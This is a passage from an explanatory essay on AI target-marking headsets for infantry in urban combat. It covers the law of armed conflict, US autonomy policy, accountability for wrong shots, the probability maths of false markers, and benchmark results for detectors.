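A gunman on the third floor has stopped the squad on the stairs. The squad leader could send soldiers around by another staircase, or ask for an armed drone or artillery. The request may take minutes, and people outside the building have to approve it. They have more time to check than anyone on the stairs, but they can see less.

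The display can give them the gunman's position and live video from the drone. It does not show residents on other floors whom no camera has picked up, so civilians may be present even when it shows no civilian symbols. A wrong marker can also do much more harm when it is used to direct artillery, because a shell may kill everyone in several flats, while a rifle shot may kill one resident.

The approving officer can ask who saw the gunman, how long ago, and whether the drone operator saw him independently or only copied the squad's marker. She can also ask for a second look with another sensor. If the procedure lets her approve the request by tapping the symbol, she might skip all of these checks.

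### What the law asks about a person

The law of armed conflict governs all these decisions. The main treaty on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same rules as binding.

Under the most basic rule, distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives but not civilians. An enemy soldier in uniform is generally a lawful target even when asleep, because the test is whether he belongs to the enemy's forces. A system that could reliably recognize uniforms might help soldiers apply that test. In many cities, though, the fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge what a person is doing and why.

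Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these laws, published guidance proposing three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm to one side, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. The link between the act and the harm must be direct. The act must also be designed to support one side and harm the other, judged by its objective purpose rather than the person's state of mind. Some governments, including that of the United States, dispute parts of the guidance, but its conditions show that whether a civilian is taking a direct part depends largely on facts that cannot be seen.

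The camera image of a woman at a window with a phone is the same whether she is telling her sister that she is alive or giving a mortar crew the squad's position, which would meet all three conditions.

| Person in the building | What accurate software might report | What the legal answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier in uniform, asleep | Person, uniform | Whether he belongs to the enemy's forces |
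| Man with a rifle outside his family's flat | Person, rifle | Whether he is fighting for the enemy or guarding against looters |
| Woman at a window with a phone | Person, phone | Whether she is helping someone to aim at the squad |
| Fighter lying beside a rifle | Person, rifle | Whether wounds have left him unable to defend himself |
| Fighter coming out with his hands up | Person, raised hands | Whether he is clearly surrendering |

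The law protects wounded fighters who can no longer defend themselves and fighters who clearly show that they intend to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A fighter can gain this protection within a second. Suppose the tracker has correctly followed an armed man along a corridor, who then drops his rifle and raises his hands. If the software keeps his earlier label, it will still mark him as hostile when the squad may no longer shoot him. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, but in a dark doorway the camera may capture only one of them.

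Protocol I also says that if soldiers cannot tell whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The Pentagon used to deny, in its legal manual, that customary law contained this presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual, so that commanders must presume people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

The law sets no percentage for how much doubt is too much, and a confidence score cannot provide one, because a score of 0.8 for "rifle" concerns only the shape of an object and not whether the man holding it belongs to a militia.

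Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must also take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances. These include checking that the target is lawful, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and stopping the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A soldier facing a figure four metres away may be able to do little except look at its hands. The squad leader could have done more while she was still across the street, such as warning the residents or sending the drone past the windows. For artillery, the officer must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and refuse the request if the harm would be excessive.

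The display could make some of these precautions easier, and a commander with a working drone feed will find it harder to argue that checking was impossible.

### Positive identification and rules of engagement

Commanders turn the law of war into rules of engagement, which are orders about when and against whom soldiers may use force. In combat, soldiers follow these orders rather than working through treaties themselves. The rules can be stricter than the law, but they cannot allow anything it forbids.

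US troops usually also need positive identification before they fire. The card that commanders issued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. A soldier makes this judgement and may base it partly on what others tell him. A rifleman often relies on a teammate who has been watching a window for ten minutes, but he can ask what the man in the window was holding and how clearly the teammate saw it. He cannot check a box on his helmet display in the same way unless the designers let him call up the original image.

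Whether a soldier may fire on a marked person also depends on the rules of engagement in force that day. If commanders have declared an enemy army hostile, soldiers may attack its members as soon as they identify them. Against people whose side is unknown, the rules may allow fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent (in US usage, the threat of imminent force). A correct "armed person" marker might therefore come close to justifying fire in the first case but fall far short in the second. The rules can change overnight without any change in how the marker looks.

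### How US policy treats a system in which a person fires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles are an example, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

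A headset worn by a soldier with an ordinary rifle fits neither definition well. The software suggests a target, and the soldier chooses it, aims and pulls the trigger. The directive probably does not cover the headset, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, as well as unguided munitions such as rifle bullets. If the Pentagon treated the headset and rifle as one weapon system, the combination would be semi-autonomous at most.

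This matters because the directive reserves its toughest checks for autonomous weapons. With a few exceptions, senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if a change to its algorithms or intended targets takes it outside what they approved. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, though officials must document why, and the Pentagon must still test them under realistic conditions. So if an update changed what a headset's software marks as a threat, the directive would not require senior officials to review the headset again.

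But a headset that can direct an armed drone is part of a weapon system's controls. Under the directive, those controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status and make plain which actions the person performs and which the machine performs.

Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A soldier with a headset judges every shot himself, but the directive sets no minimum time for that judgement and does not require him to look at anything besides the marker.

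*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this kind of gap by treating the software that connects sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then probably cover a headset linked to drones and shared targeting software. It could also cover a lot of ordinary mapping software, so officials would need to set a new limit on what it includes.

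The Army does not appear to have announced how it classifies SBMC. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Before the US military acquires a new weapon, its lawyers must also review whether the weapon is legal. They decide whether a specific rule bans it, whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that soldiers cannot direct it at a particular target. An ordinary rifle passes easily, and adding a headset does not change what the bullet does. The new risk is in how the soldier picks the target, which a review of the rifle alone would not examine.

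Countries that have joined Protocol I have a broader duty, because its Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Australia, where Anduril has promoted EagleEye, is one of them. To review a headset usefully, lawyers would need to know how often it marks residents wrongly in streets like those where soldiers will use it, and what soldiers see when it fails. They would also have to decide how large a software update must be to require another review.

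Recent US policy on counter-drone systems suggests that sensors may get little scrutiny. A September 2026 memo calls for legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information and spares non-weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not apply to infantry headsets, but they also consist largely of passive sensors.

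### US policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was due in early September. Later that month it was still not public, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The 2023 version appears to be the latest one publicly available.

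Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment while requiring that AI be reliable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. His letter covers target-recommendation systems as well as weapons, so it is more relevant to the headsets than the directive is.

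In April the military also approved a revision of its doctrine for planning strikes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, says the revision anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, says the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. The doctrine is for officers who plan strikes, so it would affect the squad's request for artillery more than a shot in a bedroom.

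Written policies do not guarantee that projects will follow them. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had permission to hire ten people and had filled three of those posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

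Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's defence bill that would require human supervision, records of how a system selected targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The bill would also have DOT&E check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the same article reports that the Pentagon has this year proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The full defence bill had not passed by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

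Work on drones is moving faster. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

International talks are unlikely to add a stronger rule soon. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites The Washington Post, US and Russian diplomats in Geneva removed two requirements from a draft UN text in September: that a person check certain AI-identified targets before an attack, and that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable.

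### The cases for and against

Trump's memorandum claims that AI can protect American troops and "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". It offers no evidence, but a serious argument supports the claim.

Soldiers without the display also shoot the wrong people. They enter dark rooms tired and afraid, with only a rough idea of where their friends are, and many bad shots happen because a soldier believes he will die if he waits. A warning from across the street lets a squad take cover or choose another staircase, so it may not have to shoot. Thermal images can reveal a family in a room that looked empty, and accurate symbols for friendly troops can stop one squad from firing at another through a wall. On this view, a soldier with the display should be compared with a frightened soldier who has none. A system with many faults could still save lives on both sides, and withholding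 it would then lead to deaths, including those of residents.

Much of the criticism from humanitarian organisations concerns weapons that could fire by themselves. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic (2023) called for a treaty, national laws and more transparent Pentagon reviews. The ICRC holds that legal duties fall on people and that software may support their judgement but must not replace it. Applied to a headset, the critics' argument is that a soldier can pull the trigger and still leave the real decision to the software.

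A soldier who has half a second to respond to a red box on his display can check very little. He may also expect more blame if he ignores a correct marker and a teammate dies than if he follows a wrong one. After fifty correct markers he has good reason to stop checking, and laboratory studies have found that people do follow wrong cues. Commanders may then plan for the speed the display allows. If they expect the squad to clear a building in ten minutes instead of twenty, soldiers lose the time they were supposed to spend looking more carefully. Critics see an example of this problem in reports that Israeli officers approved software-generated targets in Gaza after only seconds of checking.

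The supporters' argument is strongest for showing friendly positions and the weapon-sight picture, which give soldiers information without judging whether an unknown person is hostile. It is weakest for hostile markers inside a room, where soldiers have the least time and the software has only a brief view of the person. The critics are right that a human firing the weapon proves little about who made the decision. But they still need to show through experiments that soldiers would make worse decisions with the display than without it.

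How dangerous the headset is also depends heavily on orders. A commander could forbid soldiers to treat a marker as positive identification and give them enough time to follow that rule. The same headset would be more dangerous in a unit that rewarded speed.

### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose the soldier shoots the resident with the broom because his display showed a red box labelled "armed". Responsibility starts with him, and under military law he could face charges ranging from dereliction of duty to murder, depending on what he knew and intended. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is usually a defence, and investigators should judge him on the information he had at the time.

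The soldier's lawyer would argue that a reasonable soldier trusts equipment the Army gives him. A prosecutor could answer that the Army warned him in training never to fire on a marker alone. If the Army gave that warning but sent him into situations where he had no time to check anything else, it would be unfair to blame only him.

A squad leader or more senior commander may be responsible for ordering an unlawful attack. Commanders can also be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing war crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. A single honest error would rarely meet that standard. After repeated reports that the headset was marking residents as gunmen, a commander would find it harder to claim ignorance, but one who kept using it might be negligent without being guilty of a war crime.

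Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several people contribute. In the apartment building example, a scout may place the marker, a drone operator may confirm it, and an officer may approve the strike after the fighter has left. Each may have acted reasonably on what the others reported. *Just Security* describes a similar problem with drones sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and an attack violates the law, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

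The manufacturer has considerable protection in American courts. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. A US soldier wounded by a teammate who followed a wrong marker generally cannot sue the government either, under *Feres v. United States* (1950).

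Under international law, the state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts a soldier. The resident's family would still have difficulty getting compensation, because US law largely bars claims arising from combat. The military can voluntarily pay civilians it has harmed, but doing so is not an admission of fault.

To establish what the soldier saw, investigators in any of these inquiries would want the camera image, the software version, the confidence score, the source and age of the marker, and the moment it appeared. If the headset keeps no record of these, they will have to rely on the soldier's memory of a box that lasted less than a second. The records required by the Senate bill would help, but only if the final law covers equipment that recommends a target and leaves the shooting to a person.

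## What probability theory says about false markers

A headset could be 98 percent accurate even if most of the people it marked on a given day were harmless. A soldier who shot a resident might cite that figure in his defence, but it is not enough to determine how far he should have trusted the marker. That depends partly on the device's error rates and partly on how many of the people around him were fighters, which no manufacturer controls.

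### Ten fighters among a thousand people

The calculation needs three numbers. The detection rate, s, is the share of real targets that the system marks. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of non-targets that it marks. The base rate, p, is the share of everyone in view who really is a target. Then:

share of markers that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The top of the fraction covers the correct markers and the bottom covers all the markers, so the result is the system's cue reliability.

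In an invented example, a squad's headsets scan 1,000 people in a day, 10 of whom are fighters. The system marks 90 percent of fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. That puts markers on 9 fighters and about 20 of the 990 other people, so only 31 percent of the markers are on fighters.

The headset still classified 979 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. A headset that never marked anyone would be right about 990 of them, or 99 percent.

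If the squad takes the same headsets, with the same software, to a district where 100 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the headsets mark 90 fighters and 18 others, so 83 percent of the markers are right. A soldier there has more reason to trust a marker than in the district with 10 fighters, but less reason to relax about someone who is unmarked. About one unmarked person in 90 is a fighter, compared with about one in 970 in the other district.

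Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies the same formula to systems that screen whole populations for suspects, and also writes it in terms of odds. In that form, a marker multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by s/f, which is 45 for the invented headset. Odds of 1 to 99 become 45 to 99, or a 31 percent chance, while odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 1. Someone who looks only at the low false-alarm rate and concludes that a marked person is probably a fighter commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

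In the district with 10 fighters, the system could wrongly mark only one of the 990 other people if 90 percent of its markers were to be right. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the invented rate.

Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the time when it sounds, because drivers are so rarely about to crash.

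A marker that is right 31 percent of the time is still useful, because a 31 percent chance of facing a gunman is a very good reason to step behind a wall. But that chance is far too low to justify shooting, since about two of every three people shot on that basis would be bystanders.

### What the soldier's check removes

Suppose the soldier looks at all 29 marked people before he acts. An army could then truthfully say that a human had checked every target, however few false markers he rejected. If he rejects 90 percent of the false markers, about 2 of the 20 remain alongside the 9 correct ones, so 82 percent of the people he still takes for fighters are fighters. If he rejects only 20 percent, about 16 remain and the figure is 36 percent.

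Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that a person who catches the machine's false alarms will also reject some real targets. A soldier who dismissed every marker would catch all the false ones, so a test of human checking has to report both how often soldiers reject false markers and how often they reject real targets. Laboratory experiments have measured how often people follow wrong cues, though mostly in tasks simpler than checking markers in combat.

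### Repeated looks at the same person

The detector checks each person repeatedly. Suppose each check has a 2 percent chance of producing a false marker, and the checks are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The chance of at least one false marker in ten checks is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would allow 300 checks, raising the chance to 99.8 percent, so the headset would falsely mark nearly everyone at least once.

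Real video is less bad than this, because successive frames are almost the same picture. Whether a broom looks like a rifle or a broom in one frame, it will probably look the same in the next.

When neighbouring observations resemble each other, Pollanen's rough rule estimates the number of independent observations by dividing the total by twice the time over which the resemblance lasts. By this rule, 365 daily records with a resemblance lasting 30 days are worth about six independent records. If a detector's mistakes typically lasted one second, 300 frames taken over ten seconds would be worth about five independent looks, and the chance of a false marker in that time would be roughly 10 percent. Pollanen calls the rule a heuristic and developed it for surveillance records, so its use here is only illustrative.

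The same resemblance makes it less effective for the tracker to require several detections in a row. A coat that triggers one false detection can easily trigger five in a row, since five frames take only a sixth of a second. If the frames were independent, a false alarm would pass a five-frame requirement only about once in 300 million tries.

Looks at the same person on different days, in different light and from different angles are closer to independent, so a resident who walks past ten patrols in a week may have a chance closer to 18 percent of getting a false marker at least once.

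### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates the quality of a detector from the choice of threshold, the score above which the detector draws a box.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes have pressures between 10 and 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. Wherever the doctor sets the cutoff, some healthy people will fall above it or some people with glaucoma will fall below it, and usually both.

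A detector's scores for rifles and brooms overlap in the same way. In this theory, sensitivity means how well the scores separate the two groups. (Medical writers often use the word for the detection rate.) Better cameras, more pixels or better training can improve sensitivity. Moving the threshold leaves it unchanged and only trades misses for false alarms.

In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) calculate how one diagnostic test performs at three different thresholds. The table gives their rounded rates. The last two columns apply the formula above to the districts of 1,000 people, as if a headset had the same rates as the test.

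| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Markers right with 10 fighters | Markers right with 100 fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 69% | 1% | 14% |
| Middle | 84% | 16% | 5% | 37% |
| Strict | 31% | 1% | 24% | 78% |

This detector has the same sensitivity in every row and is weaker than the invented headset. At the strict threshold it misses about seven of every ten fighters, and most of its markers in the district with 10 fighters are still wrong.

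### What each mistake costs

Which threshold is best depends on the base rate and on how bad each mistake would be, as Swets and colleagues explain. In its simplest form, the rule is to mark someone when the probability that he is a target is higher than:

cost of a false marker / (cost of a false marker + cost of a miss)

If a false marker and a missed fighter are equally bad, the system should mark anyone who is more likely than not to be a fighter. If a false marker is nine times as bad as a miss, the system should mark only people who are at least 90 percent likely to be fighters. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false marker, 10 percent is enough.

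The rarer fighters are, the stronger the evidence in the image must be to reach that probability. If a miss and a false marker are equally bad, the evidence must favour "fighter" by 99 to 1 in the district with 10 fighters, but only by 9 to 1 in the district with 100. To meet the 99-to-1 requirement, the detector in the table would need a threshold so strict that it marked only about one fighter in ten. A mediocre detector is therefore of little use where fighters are rare, unless somebody decides that misses are much worse than false markers.

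Kaivanto and Steel also show how to work backwards from a threshold to the values that would justify it. At the middle threshold in the table, the system marks anyone whose score is slightly more typical of a fighter than of a non-fighter. With 10 fighters among 1,000 people, that setting is best only if missing one fighter is as bad as wrongly marking 99 other people. The developer may have kept a default setting without ever considering this trade-off, but it would still affect the squad and the residents.

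Kaivanto and Steel build on the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that how sure people need to be before they accept a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, a drug company should be more certain that its product contains no lethal dose of poison than a manufacturer needs to be about a batch of belt buckles. For a headset, somebody has to compare the danger to a soldier from an unmarked gunman with the danger to a resident from a false marker, and engineering skill does not qualify anyone to do that.

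Wolf argues that the commander must weigh these errors against each other as part of the legal duty to take feasible precautions. In practice, a contractor may choose the threshold months earlier without knowing where the squad will go. A commander who could adjust it would know something about the district, but the residents, who suffer most of the harm from false markers, would still have no say.

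The harm a false marker does also depends on what the soldier does next. Swets and colleagues describe a breast-cancer test in which a more lenient threshold finds another 15 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alerts another 30 of every 100 women without cancer. Doctors might reasonably accept this, because an alert leads to more scans or a biopsy rather than straight to surgery. For the same reason, a lenient threshold could suit a headset if soldiers took every marker as a reason to look again, but it would be reckless if they fired at markers.

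Swets and colleagues suggest that a system can have several thresholds, each leading to a different action. A headset might show a faint outline when there is enough evidence to make a second look worthwhile, and a solid box when the evidence is much stronger. Soldiers could still treat the outline as weaker permission to shoot.

Even harmless false markers are a problem, because people who see too many of them start to ignore the correct ones. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automatic alarm and the person watching it as one system. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they showed that this system may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Lowering the display's detection threshold to catch every fighter could therefore make the squad worse at finding them.

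### When soldier and software share a picture

Testers can measure the error rates of the software and the soldier separately and multiply them to find how often both will be wrong, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Suppose that 970 of the 990 people who are not fighters appear in clear images. The other 20 appear in bad ones, each standing in a dim doorway and holding something long and thin. The software marks all 20 and none of the 970. A soldier who studies the same images judges the 970 correctly but mistakes 16 of the 20 for gunmen.

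In separate tests, the software would have a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and the soldier 1.6 percent. In use, the two would agree on a wrong target 16 times a day, because the same bad images would cause both sets of mistakes. An official who multiplied the two rates would get about 0.03 percent and might expect such an agreement only about once every three days, even though both tests were accurate.

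In the district with 10 fighters, one marker from the invented headset raises the chance that someone is a fighter from 1 percent to 31 percent. A second, independent marker of the same strength would raise it to 95 percent. But the chance should stay close to 31 percent if the second marker comes from similar software analyzing the same image, or if the only confirmation is from a soldier who has noticed nothing new in it. Swets and colleagues warn more generally that counting the same information twice doubles its weight and distorts the estimate. Automation bias makes the soldier's opinion even less independent, because he has already seen the marker.

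Wolf distinguishes between a person who reviews the data the machine has used and one who checks a feature it has not used. His example of the second kind of check comes from a disputed press report about Lavender, an Israeli system said to have suggested people as targets. According to the report, officers checked only that the suggested person was male. This check added new information, but it could not reveal that a man was a civilian.

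It might be more useful to view the figure from the other side with a drone, or to wait until he starts sweeping. A soldier with see-through glasses also gets some separate evidence from his own eyes, although darkness affects them as well as the camera. A soldier with a video display may be looking at the same frame the software just misread.

People and software do not always make the same mistakes. Software may mark a coat on a hook that nobody would take for a man, and a tired soldier may overlook a rifle barrel that the software finds at once. If most of the mistakes each makes are ones the other would avoid, the pair can do much better than either alone. To find out, testers would have to show both the same images and count the mistakes they share.

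### The numbers the formula needs

The theory doesn't supply real values of s, f and p for a city, and nobody appears to have published them for an infantry headset. The base rate may be the hardest to know, because fighters hide and families leave as the fighting approaches. If the invented headset keeps the same error rates, 18 percent of its markers are right when one person in 200 is a fighter, and 92 percent are right when one in five is. A commander who doesn't know which base rate is closer to the truth can't tell soldiers how much to trust a marker.

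The false-alarm rate is also likely to vary. It could be low in a well-lit square and much higher on a street where builders are carrying tools. It also depends on what testers count. If the software also examines 1,000 coats, posters and shop dummies and marks 2 percent of them, that adds another 20 false markers, and the share of correct markers in the district with 10 fighters falls from 31 percent to 18 percent.

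Buyers should be careful with the phrase "false-positive rate," which can mean either the share of harmless people whom the system marks (2 percent in the main example) or the share of markers that are wrong (69 percent). Wolf defines it in the first sense but later uses the second, in a worked example where the rate is 1 in 100 because 99 percent of the people classified as targets are targets.

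Combat records would not be enough to calculate f. A unit may eventually learn whom it shot, but it will seldom learn whether the marked people it passed by were armed. The calculation also requires a count of the hundreds of people the headset correctly left unmarked, and nobody keeps one. Developers therefore have to estimate f from images in which they already know who is holding a rifle.

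## Tests of the recognition software

Developers estimate these error rates using benchmarks, which are collections of images in which people have drawn a correct box around every object of interest. The software draws its own boxes, and a program compares the two sets. Most public benchmarks relevant to an infantry headset come from research on driverless cars and security cameras. They contain many images of city streets but very few of people trying to hide.

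A headset may need software to find people, spot weapons in their hands, tell one side's uniform from the other's, and judge who is hostile. Researchers have tested person detection thoroughly and weapon detection fairly often. There appears to be no public test of telling uniforms apart, or of judging hostile intent in a city.

### How researchers score a detector

A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Researchers call cue reliability "precision" and the detection rate "recall".

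Both figures change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers lower it in steps, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the average precision (AP), which is 1, or 100 percent, for a perfect detector. "mAP50" is the mean AP across all the object types in the test, under the half-overlap rule. Versions that require closer overlap give lower scores.

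A headset runs its detector at one confidence threshold, and detectors with similar average precision (AP) can perform very differently at that threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compared two small detectors that both had an AP of around 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3 percent of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 percent. Users could not have known this in advance without their own labelled images. If an army replaced a headset's detector in a software update and kept the old threshold, it could double the number of missed gunmen even though the advertised AP hardly changed.

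### Finding a person

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22 percent of the pedestrians. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 6 percent, and the worst, MGAN, missed 42 percent.

The test left out anyone less than 60 pixels tall. A man 40 metres away would be about 40 pixels tall on the thermal camera described earlier, which has a 40-degree view, so the test included no one that small.

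The software missed people more often when parts of their bodies were hidden. When an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, the miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 5 for an eye, ear or nose. Several body parts are often hidden at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one of them. The higher miss rate for hidden legs is a problem in urban combat, because window sills, parked cars and rubble usually hide the legs first.

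*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on KITTI, a set of images from German roads. Its detector missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 percent of largely hidden ones.

Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people standing with their legs together about 7 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent, and people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the camera. They missed people with bent elbows about 5 points less often. This might make a man holding a rifle easier to detect, although people with bent elbows in ordinary street photographs are often holding phones or shopping.

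The US Army has tested this kind of software in a mock urban area, on robots rather than helmets. *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022) describes how three companies brought four-legged robots with cameras to a test site in Maryland, where actors walked between buildings, stood at windows and got out of a car.

From about 30 metres, one company's system detected most people almost as soon as they came into view, including people on stairs and a balcony. It sometimes lost them in shadow, and it did not find a person behind a window until the operator zoomed in. Another company's system also needed the operator to zoom in to find an actor at a lower window, and it never found the one at the upper window. It also seemed to detect people less well when the robot moved and the cameras shook, as they would on a running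 soldier's helmet.

In runs that appear to have taken place on a wooded trail, the third system could not reliably detect people from 140 metres or from 70, so the testers moved it closer, to about 40 metres. Even there it consistently detected only one of the actors, who was about 6 feet 2 inches tall. The testers suspected that the software had a height threshold.

These were off-the-shelf systems from 2022, and an army could buy better ones today. But the testers told the companies what the actors would do and let them aim and zoom the cameras beforehand, and a soldier at a street corner gets no such notice.

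### Darkness, smoke and blur

Researchers often simulate bad conditions by artificially degrading clear photographs. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) includes such results for FSCE, a 2021 detector, on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street images. The scores cover every type of object in the images, not only people. The last column gives a rough equivalent for a helmet camera, which the test did not include.

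| Damage to the image | Score | Rough equivalent for a helmet camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | A clear, steady view |
| Fog | 37.1% | Thin smoke or dust |
| Low contrast | 31.9% | A person about as warm as the wall, in a thermal image |
| Motion blur | 21.5% | A quick turn of the head |
| JPEG compression | 20.4% | Video squeezed through a weak radio link |
| Random noise | 7.4% | An amplified image of an unlit room |

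The fog result looks encouraging, but an even grey haze interferes with detection much less than a smoke grenade in a stairwell. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much worse detectors perform on people in battlefield smoke or dust. The blur result is probably more relevant, since soldiers turn their heads fastest when they most need a warning.

Thermal cameras do not need light. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reports an AP of 89.1 percent, even under a strict overlap rule, for a detector meant for road crossings with traffic lights. The researchers trained and tested it on their own thermal images, so the detector is unlikely to score much higher elsewhere. The score does not measure how much accuracy a headset would lose between noon and midnight, and there seems to be no public measurement of that.

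In the Army's test in Maryland, one company's thermal camera detected an actor whom its colour cameras missed entirely, possibly because of the sun's position. But over the whole test, the company's thermal detections were less reliable than its colour ones, perhaps partly because off-the-shelf software is usually trained on colour photographs.

### Moving to an unfamiliar city

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it. For example, Onyenweaku and colleagues took a detector trained on KITTI's images of German roads and tested it on 350 images of streets in Lagos, Nigeria. It scored 0.45 (mAP50), compared with 0.88 on other KITTI images.

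During training, a network learns the patterns that usually accompany people in its images. These can include their clothes, how closely they stand together and what is behind them. Many of these patterns are different in Lagos, and the network has no separate concept of a person to use instead.

The same team also tested a second detector, trained on a benchmark of city pedestrians called CityPersons, and it scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images. The two training sets differ in size, crowding, variety and camera, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped. The team also labelled the Lagos images itself, and differences in labelling could account for part of the first detector's drop from 0.88 to 0.45. Even so, an army that had seen only the first detector's score of 0.88 would have had no warning that it could fall so far on other images.

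*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two earlier studies of detectors in unfamiliar conditions and concludes that these conditions do harm mainly by causing the detectors to miss objects. Misses are more dangerous to a squad than false alarms, because soldiers will soon notice boxes on lampposts but may take a blank display to mean that the street is quiet.

### Uneven errors across groups of people

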